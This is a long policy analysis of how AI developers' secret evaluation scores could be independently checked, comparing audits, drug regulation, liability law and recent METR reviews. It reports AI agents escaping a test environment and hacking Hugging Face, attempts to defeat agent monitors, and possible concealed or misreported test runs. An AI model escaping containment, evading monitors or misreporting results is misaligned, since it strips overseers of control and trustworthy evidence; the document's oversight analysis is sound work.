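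By 2016 there was general agreement that Tamiflu shortens symptoms by up to a day, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Studies of severely ill patients suggested that it saved lives, but they were not randomised, and no trial could settle the question. Opening the trial reports resolved much of the dispute over what had happened in the trials, but it could not show whether Tamiflu saves lives, because the trials had not tested that.

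### A specimen opinion

An opinion on the running example can be short and informative. In this version, the checker has repeated the crashed runs and read a sample of logs, but the developer has withheld some records.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer states that its model solved 184 of 400 tasks (46%), below its danger threshold of 200. |
| Suite and model | Suite version 3.1 and the release version of the model. The developer registered both on 1 September 2026, before testing. |
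| Work done | The checker recounted all 400 results, supervised a repeat of the 40 crashed runs and read the logs of 76 other recorded failures, chosen at random. Computing records from the cloud provider showed no unreported runs. |
| Access refused | The developer withheld the logs of six recorded failures because they contain a partner's confidential code. The checker counted all six as successes. |
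| Errors found | Five crashed runs succeeded when repeated, so the score should be at least 189. The checker found no other errors. |
| Hardest judgement | Whether to repeat crashes that the model's own programs had caused. The checker repeated them all, which is the cautious choice. |
| Opinion | In the checker's opinion, the model scored below 200 on this suite under the registered conditions. |
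| Confidence | Reasonable assurance. If the true score were 200 or more, the checker would have had at least a 95% chance of finding another misrecorded success, assuming that its readers could recognise one. |
| Not covered | Whether more time or better tools would raise the score, whether the tasks represent AI research as a whole, and whether the developer forged its logs. |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its tools. |

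This is a clean opinion, because neither the five errors nor the six missing logs could bring the total to 200. An ordinary clean audit opinion would not list such small errors, but the checker should list them here because the score is so close to the threshold.

The developer's refusal to share six logs added about 70 hours to the check, because the checker had to read 76 logs instead of 41 to reach the same confidence. If the developer had withheld 11 logs, counting them as successes would have brought the total to exactly 200, and the checker would have had to disclaim an opinion. If 16 of the crashed runs had succeeded, the opinion would have been adverse.

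A financial audit has no equivalent of the expiry date, since it covers a year that has already ended. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### Checking the redactions

The checker will also write a longer report that the developer wants to redact before publication. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version or a summary. Readers then need some way to know that the redactions don't conceal unfavorable findings.

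EMA's procedure for document requests is a useful model. The company has five working days to propose redactions and justify them. EMA then rules on the proposals and sends the company a table of its decisions. An AI checker could do the same and publish a version of the table that does not reveal the secrets:

| Proposed redaction | Developer's reason | Checker's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the tasks | Could leak into a model's training | Accept |
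| Design of the company's chips | Trade secret | Accept, but say that the test used the company's own chips |
| Number of crashed runs | Commercially sensitive | Reject, because the claim depends on it |
| Time limit for each task | Would help competitors | Reject, because the harm is small and readers need it to judge the test |

The checker has to determine whether the information is really confidential and whether removing it would mislead readers. It could then attest: "The checker has read the full report. Every redaction protects legitimately confidential information, and none hides a fact that would change a reader's view of the claim."

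Sometimes a fact is both dangerous to publish and important to the conclusion, such as a method of attack that a biological test missed. The checker could report that the test has a serious gap without naming the method, and give the details to a regulator. If the developer won't allow even that, the checker should refuse to sign the attestation. The developer should also give an outside party a code computed from the full report, as it would for its run logs.

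### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. The level is separate from the verdict, so an auditor could have very high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor assumes | Can it detect deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | No |
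| 2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety documents and staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | It can catch cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | The model's internal workings, its training data, and any staff or process | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | It can catch most concealment |
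| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and several independent audit teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Yes, this is its purpose |

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 already achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

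The specimen opinion corresponds roughly to level 2, where auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations. At level 1, the auditor would probably run its own tests and take the developer's 184 successes largely on trust.

Level 3's computing checks are designed to find undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. They would probably miss a developer that secretly runs the suite five times and reports the lowest score, because a run of 400 tasks is tiny by comparison. Only level 4 is designed to find hidden jobs this small. A checker of secret evaluation suites should therefore set a much lower limit for unexplained computing than an auditor looking for secret training.

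Brundage and colleagues consider the higher levels appropriate when a company has strong incentives to cut corners. A developer just below a danger threshold has such incentives. Until those levels are available, a checker can give such a developer only an opinion that assumes its logs are genuine, and should state that assumption as prominently as the score.

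## Making false statements costly

A checker who can't rule out forged logs has to assume that the developer did not forge them. The assumption is safer if a developer that lies, or a checker who doesn't look properly, stands to lose a lot. Auditors and drug companies can face lawsuits, prison or exclusion from the market, although some of these threats are rarely carried out.

### Who may sue an auditor

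A company can sue its auditor for careless work because the two have a contract. If the company fails, whoever takes it over can sue instead. In 2018 an American judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million to the federal agency that had taken over Colonial Bank, where PwC had missed a large fraud. PwC later settled for $335 million. Lenders and investors have no contract with the auditor, and courts have been much less willing to let them sue.

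The auditor Touche certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. Touche supplied 32 signed copies of its report, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on a copy and lost money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court would not hold Touche liable to Ultramares for carelessness, because that could create "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". It did let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud, and said that gross carelessness could be evidence of fraud.

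The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, was more generous to people who rely on others' statements in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had asked a client's bank whether the client was creditworthy, received a reassuring answer and lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The Lords ruled that people who give information or advice may owe a duty of care to someone they know will rely on it. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

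*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited that duty. Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo claimed that the company had lost more than £400,000. The Lords ruled that even if the auditors had been careless, they owed Caparo no such duty. The purpose of a statutory audit was to help shareholders as a body supervise the managers, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

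American states now differ on who can sue an auditor. Some stay close to *Ultramares*, while many let a lender sue if the auditor knew that the lender, or a small group including it, would use the accounts. A few have gone further and allowed suits by anyone whose reliance on the accounts the auditor could have foreseen.

### Two standards in American securities law

Congress gave investors stronger rights when a company sells new securities. The company must first file a registration statement with audited accounts. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the auditor liable for errors in those accounts unless it can prove that it investigated properly. In most other cases, investors have to sue for fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which is much harder.

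| | Registration statement (Section 11) | Fraud (Rule 10b-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their securities to the offering | Buyers and sellers of any security |
| The auditor's state of mind | The auditor must prove that it investigated reasonably and believed the accounts | The investor must prove intent or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Reliance on the false statement | Usually presumed | The investor must prove it, although courts often presume it for widely traded shares |
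| Cause of the loss | The auditor must prove that something else caused it | The investor must prove that the false statement caused it |

*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) shows how much the burden of proof matters. Investors in a builder of bowling alleys sued its auditor, Peat Marwick, under Section 11. An accountant at the firm had spent about 20 hours checking whether the company's position had worsened since the audit. He asked the managers questions but didn't verify their replies, and the judge found him "too easily satisfied with glib answers". Peat Marwick lost because it could not prove that it had investigated properly.

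In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the head of a small brokerage had stolen customers' money for years and forbidden anyone else to open his mail. Customers argued that a careful auditor would have discovered the mail rule and then the fraud. The Supreme Court ruled that carelessness was not enough for liability under Rule 10b-5. An evaluator who accepted a developer's explanation for 40 crashed runs without checking would probably be liable under a carelessness standard but not under the Court's.

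### Putting an executive's name to the accounts

Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company have had to personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

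In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to stand trial under this law. He had run HealthSouth, a hospital company whose staff had invented about $2.7 billion in profits. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, which required less proof, ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.

Executives can also lose pay over false accounts they knew nothing about. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can reclaim bonuses and profits on share sales that the company's two top executives received in the 12 months after it first published the false accounts. In 2011 the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

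Both rules would suit an AI developer. A senior executive could certify that the safety report covers every run and discloses every change that staff made after seeing the total. If the executive had to repay part of their bonus when the statement proved false, they would no longer benefit from not asking whether it was true.

### Sanctions against drug companies

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. It is now trying to withdraw approval of Tavneos partly on this ground. Withdrawal threatens a company's income from the drug, which can far exceed any fine. But patients may also lose a useful treatment, and the company can keep selling the drug while it contests the decision.

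Another sanction can affect a company's other drugs as well. In the late 1980s, investigators found that makers of generic drugs had bribed FDA staff and that some had submitted tests of the brand-name product as tests of their own copies. The FDA responded in 1991 with its Application Integrity Policy. Under this policy, if the agency finds a pattern of false data that puts a company's applications in doubt, it can stop reviewing them until the company has investigated, usually with outside consultants, and shown which data are reliable.

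In 2009 the FDA applied this policy to a factory of the Indian company Ranbaxy, after concluding that the factory had falsified test data. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2013 and paid $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator or large customer that found one seriously false score would stop accepting any of the developer's internal results until an outside checker had examined the rest. The delay could deter a company with frequent releases more than a fine would.

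A 1992 law also requires the FDA to permanently debar anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with a drug's development or approval. A debarred person may not work in any capacity for a company with a drug application. Lying to a federal agency about something material is itself a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

Even a press release can lead to a criminal conviction. In 2002 the biotech company InterMune announced that its drug Actimmune had reduced deaths from a lung disease by 70% in patients with mild to moderate cases. The trial had failed on its primary endpoint, and the company had defined this group of patients after seeing the results. A larger trial later found no survival benefit. The figures in the press release were accurate, but in 2009 a jury convicted the chief executive, Scott Harkonen, of wire fraud for presenting them misleadingly. The judge sentenced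 him to six months of home confinement and a $20,000 fine, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021.

Some scientists thought the prosecution criminalised an ordinary, if bad, habit of interpretation. Their concern is reasonable, since researchers often disagree about subgroups. The concern would be smaller if the law punished only failure to disclose facts, such as at what point InterMune chose the subgroup, and left the interpretation open to argument.

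### Registry fines that nobody pays

The fines for failing to register a trial or post its results look severe. At $10,000 a day, one trial would incur $3.65 million in fines over a year. *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, puts the current maximum higher, at $15,107 a day. Knowingly submitting false information to the registry is also a violation.

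The FDA appears to have collected no fines. Its public table of notices and penalties, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, listed eight formal notices and no fines as of mid-2026. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* also reports that the agency had never imposed a fine. Six of the eight entries show a later response letter, so formal notices evidently get attention, but the FDA rarely sends them.

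Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to issue at least 250 preliminary notices a year and fine anyone who ignored a formal notice, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

Fines may also become slower to impose. *Wulferic, LLC v. FDA*, by McKnight, Bender and Barrett, describes a 2025 ruling by a federal court in Texas that a company facing FDA fines under tobacco law had a right to a jury trial. If other courts extend this reasoning to the trial registry, the FDA would have to take each contested fine to court. Designers of a registry for AI tests should therefore prefer consequences that need no decision by an official, such as automatically marking a result as overdue.

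### Does liability make audits better?

Researchers can't easily compare audits with and without liability, because nearly every country imposes some liability. They have instead compared places where liability is stronger or weaker, and the results are mixed.

Khurana and Raman (2004) found that investors accepted a lower return from American companies audited by one of the four largest firms, which suggests that they trusted those accounts more. The study found no such difference in Australia, Canada or Britain, where the firms had the same brand names but much less reason to fear lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits may therefore explain the greater trust, although the countries differ in many other ways.

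Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) avoided some of this problem by comparing American states. When a struggling company's state made it easier for outsiders to sue auditors, auditors were more likely to warn that the company might not survive. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) found a similar effect over time. After Congress made securities lawsuits harder to bring in 1995, auditors gave fewer such warnings to companies that later went bankrupt.

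But an auditor can issue a warning to protect itself without checking more carefully. Lennox and Li (2012) also found no decline in audit quality when British audit firms began to change their legal form to protect partners' personal wealth. The evidence supports the claim that liability changes what auditors report. It is weaker on whether liability makes them find more errors, and it gives little reason to think that ever larger damages would keep improving their work.

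Auditors have long argued that increasing their liability has three drawbacks, and there is some evidence for each. One is that auditors word their reports defensively. In 2002 a Scottish court ruled that an auditor might owe a duty to a bank that it knew was relying on the accounts, partly because the auditor had not disclaimed responsibility. British auditors soon began adding a paragraph to their reports disclaiming responsibility to anyone except the company and its shareholders as a body.

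Legal liability can also raise audit fees. Seetharaman, Gul and Lynn (2002) found that British auditors charged more when a client sold securities in the United States, where the risk of being sued is greater, but not when it sold them in other foreign markets. The higher fees may be worthwhile if they paid for more checking, but some of the increase probably just covered the legal risk.

Liability can also reduce the number of firms. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American accounting firm, went bankrupt in 1990 and blamed the lawsuits against it. Andersen collapsed after a criminal indictment over Enron, which left four large firms. When KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors let it avoid a criminal conviction by paying $456 million and accepting supervision. With so few firms left, a punishment that destroyed one would also have hurt thousands of its clients.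 Qualified AI evaluators are in even shorter supply.

### Caps and safe harbours

Some countries cap the damages an auditor has to pay. Germany's cap for a careless audit of a listed company was €4 million when Wirecard was found to be missing €1.9 billion. After that scandal, Germany raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence in audits of listed companies. The distinction is sensible because a cap on ordinary mistakes keeps firms in business, while a cap on recklessness mainly protects firms that clients and investors should avoid.

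A safe harbour protects certain statements completely. Since 1995, American companies have had one for forecasts, as long as they identify the main things that could prove the forecasts wrong. Without it, companies might stop publishing forecasts. An AI developer could reasonably ask for the same protection when it predicts what its next model will be able to do. It doesn't need that protection when it reports the score on a finished test, because the score is a fact about the past.

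### Could anyone sue over a secret score?

Together, these cases show that a successful claim for damages over a false statement usually needs a definite statement, a duty to the person who relied on it, a standard of care that the defendant fell below, a loss that the statement caused, and a defendant who can pay. Most of these are hard to establish when the statement reports a secret AI evaluation result.

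Suppose the invented developer reports 184 successes out of 400, and the true total turns out to be 204. The report of 184 is a definite statement. The statement "below our danger threshold" is nearly as definite if the developer has fixed the threshold at 200, but less so if the threshold is only "indicative", as OpenAI calls the one for its debugging suite. Courts often dismiss general assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously, as too vague to mislead anyone.

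Developers can't avoid liability just by calling a claim an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the US Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. By the same reasoning, "we believe the model is below the threshold" could mislead readers who don't know that 40 runs crashed.

It is harder to say who is entitled to rely on a system card. A developer publishes it free for anyone to read, which is close to the situation that worried the court in *Ultramares*. Business customers could solve this by writing the score into their contracts as a warranty. Investors who bought shares because of the score might have a claim for fraud. But the victim of a hacker who used the model has probably never read the card, so they would have to sue over the unsafe product instead of the false statement.

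The standard of care for AI evaluations is also unsettled. Someone who accuses an auditor of negligence can cite detailed auditing standards, but no comparable rules specify how long a model should get for each task or when staff must repeat a crashed run. A registered plan would help. If the developer promised in the plan to repeat crashed runs and didn't, a court would not need an expert to testify about what careful evaluators normally do.

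Proving the loss is probably the greatest obstacle. After a company corrects false accounts, its share price may fall the same day, and economists can estimate how much of the fall the correction caused. The victim of an AI-assisted attack, however, would have to show that an honest score would have triggered safeguards, and that those safeguards would have stopped the attack. When the evaluation is a suite of engineering tasks, the danger is that the model speeds up work on its successors, so a different model might cause the harm years later. A fixed penalty for the false statement avoids this problem because nobody has to prove a loss.

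The largest developers could pay substantial damages, but many evaluators could not. A small non-profit that charged $500,000 for a check could not cover a $1 billion loss, and might refuse the work if it would be liable for one. Its liability for honest mistakes could be capped at a few times its fee and backed by compulsory insurance, with no cap if it knowingly or recklessly approved a false score.

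### False-statement laws for AI developers

California has removed several of these obstacles by letting the state sue. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which they may do in a system card. If they redact anything, they must keep the original for five years, which would preserve evidence for a later case.

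The state does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, but the penalty is small. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban covers smaller ones too. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. They also exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption resembles the auditor's defence under Section 11, and a developer that had never looked into 40 crashed runs might struggle to use it.

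A false score on engineering tasks might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control. Speeding up AI research is not one of those types. The ban on misleading statements about a developer's own framework fits better, if the framework includes a threshold for the ability to speed up AI research and the developer claims to have followed the framework.

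A similar ban in New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original limits were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act gives private citizens no right to sue. DWT warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws.

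Neither penalty will deter much if nobody can discover that a statement is false. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but not to let anyone recalculate a secret score.

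### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

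Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, not under SB 53's ban on false statements. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state had already decided the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Under the older Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public.

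The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. In an earlier case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, California courts counted about 240,000 separate violations and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million. If a court treated one misleading safety report as a single violation, it could fine each defendant at most $2,500, but if it counted 100,000 Californian readers separately, the maximum would be $250 million.

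The suit could therefore establish whether general assurances about secret internal testing are specific enough to be punished if they are false. It could also show how much of the underlying evidence a state can obtain. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and a court could order the company to hand over more.

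Bonta's suit does not appear to test whether a developer is liable for a false evaluation score. Its main accusations concern containment and monitoring, and an attack on another company is much easier to see than 16 successes recorded as failures. A win for Bonta would also not necessarily require outside checks in future. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a forum post comparing the states' cases against OpenAI, notes that some other states' suits ask courts to halt new development or testing until third parties have verified the company's safeguards.

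## How AI developers' internal results are checked now

Penalties for a false score deter nobody if outsiders can't find out that it is false. That usually depends on the developer, which decides whether to invite an evaluator and negotiates what the evaluator may see and publish. METR, a non-profit evaluator, describes these terms in many of its reports, so outsiders can compare its work with that of auditors and drug regulators.

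By early November 2026, METR's *Updates* page listed pre-release tests of Claude and GPT models, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. It did not list any check of OpenAI's debugging suite or KernelGen 1P. The closest precedents are checks of other internal evidence, some of it about AI research.

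### Repeating a test, reviewing its method, reviewing the argument

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a guide to outside assessments in August 2025. The guide distinguishes three ways to confirm a developer's own results. The table applies them to the running example.

| Type of check | What the checker would do | What the checker could miss |
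|---|---|---|
| Replication testing | Run the 400 tasks again with the same prompts and scoring | A badly chosen set of tasks |
| Methodology review | Ask whether the tasks resemble real AI research and whether the rule for crashed runs is sound | Mistakes made while running the test |
| Holistic review | Ask whether a score below 200 justifies the developer's conclusion about risk | Differences between the documents and what happened |

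The Forum's guide gives almost exactly this example. It recommends repeating the tests if a developer reports that its model is narrowly below a danger threshold for autonomous AI research. But the guide describes practices that member companies use or have considered, and doesn't require them to follow any. It also advises giving assessors only the minimum information they need. None of the three types includes a search for runs that the developer never reported.

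OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to exceed the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the methodology and made 17 recommendations about the experiments, within a deliberately narrow scope that OpenAI had set. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review.

Anthropic has mostly used holistic reviews. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR had both the public and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what readers were missing. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March. Reviewers can expose a weak argument this way, but they mostly take the results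 behind it on trust.

### A survey of 16 employees

A later review shows what a careful reader can find without repeating any tests. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of its tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

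The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five did not directly answer the question even after the follow-up. The accurate count was 15 participants who thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold and one missing answer.

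Anthropic had rechecked only the worrying answers, which could bias the result in the same way as ChemoCentryx's search for Tavneos patients wrongly counted as failures. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also criticised the wording of the survey, which told employees that their answers would help decide whether to rule out a danger level.

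METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR based its own judgment partly on its tests of the model and partly on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research during months of public use. Assessing the evidence separately from the claim was useful because if METR had only announced its agreement, it would have made a weak survey look reliable.

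METR published two reviews of the report, one based on the version it received and the other taking account of Anthropic's expected corrections. It recommends the first to readers. Publishing both keeps the original error on record, much as a trial registry keeps old versions of an entry.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR later gained much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

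The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It then varied the analysis, as FDA statisticians do. Other analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

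Adding internal scores for recent unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR could recalculate the trend from the scores, but had less opportunity to check whether the scores were right.

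METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts of the same evidence. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

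The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it did not misreport what the company believed. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two, just as readers of "below the danger threshold" could not tell that a model was 16 successes short of it.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that they appeared to have crossed it.

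Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update, but outsiders would need to know which results the company had seen when it made the change to judge it.

They can't examine much of the other evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table resembles the table of redactions that EMA's procedure suggests, except that Anthropic had the final say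 on what to remove.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as necessary to get it. He also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the full evidence without Anthropic's consent.

### When the outside tests are too easy

Evaluators can avoid relying on a developer's scores by running their own tasks, provided the tasks are hard enough. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some based on AI research. The model solved several that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks and said it would need to develop harder ones.

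It still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion on its own tests, past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

By September, the developer's information had become the main evidence, along with background trends. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR's (2026) evidence from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days of access to the model and ran a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task.

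These two evaluations point to a problem, though they don't prove a trend. As models become too capable for outside evaluators' tasks to measure, the evaluators have to rely more on the developer's results, which they were supposed to check. A summary that draws on 212 benchmark scores may look more thorough than one based on 38 tasks, but it protects less well against a false score if the evaluator hasn't checked any of the 212.

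### Six days at OpenAI

METR came closest to tracing results back to source records when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

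OpenAI chose the dates and seven questions that the investigation would cover. It did not cover earlier incidents, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's internal investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report on the attack before publication, and its task did not include confirming the report's claims.

The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they reported gaps. This was to OpenAI's credit, but the researchers still depended on OpenAI for the missing records, whereas a financial auditor looking for a company's hidden debts would write to its banks.

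Some readers objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while restricting what the investigators could do. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent, but it has also asked for outside experts who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder.

### Tests by governments

Government institutes also test some models before release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is the AI Security Institute.

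The two institutes used public benchmarks and their own tests, shared their findings with the developers before release and published technical reports. They warned that their time and resources had been limited. Taxpayers paid for the work, and the agreements were voluntary.

Tests like these can show that a model is more capable than its developer reported, but not whether the developer counted its own results correctly, because an institute that runs its own tasks never sees the developer's 40 crashed runs. Government testing is also partly tied to private evaluation, since METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

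### Who can change the report

METR took no payment from the developers for the OpenAI investigation, the Mythos 5.1 evaluation or the assessment at Anthropic. It accepted free use of their models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on fees from developers.

METR still depends on developers' goodwill for access. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, it says it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and its admission is commendably frank, but a similar admission in an audit report would alarm investors.

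Developers have also had considerable power over what METR publishes:

| METR's check in 2026 | Developer's power over the text | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| February risk report, published in May | Anthropic could redact it or veto publication | No redactions |
| OpenAI investigation, August | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms | Removed some figures and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 |
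| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text | Extent of edits not stated |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October | Anthropic could redact it or veto publication | No redactions, but minor wording changes after feedback |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

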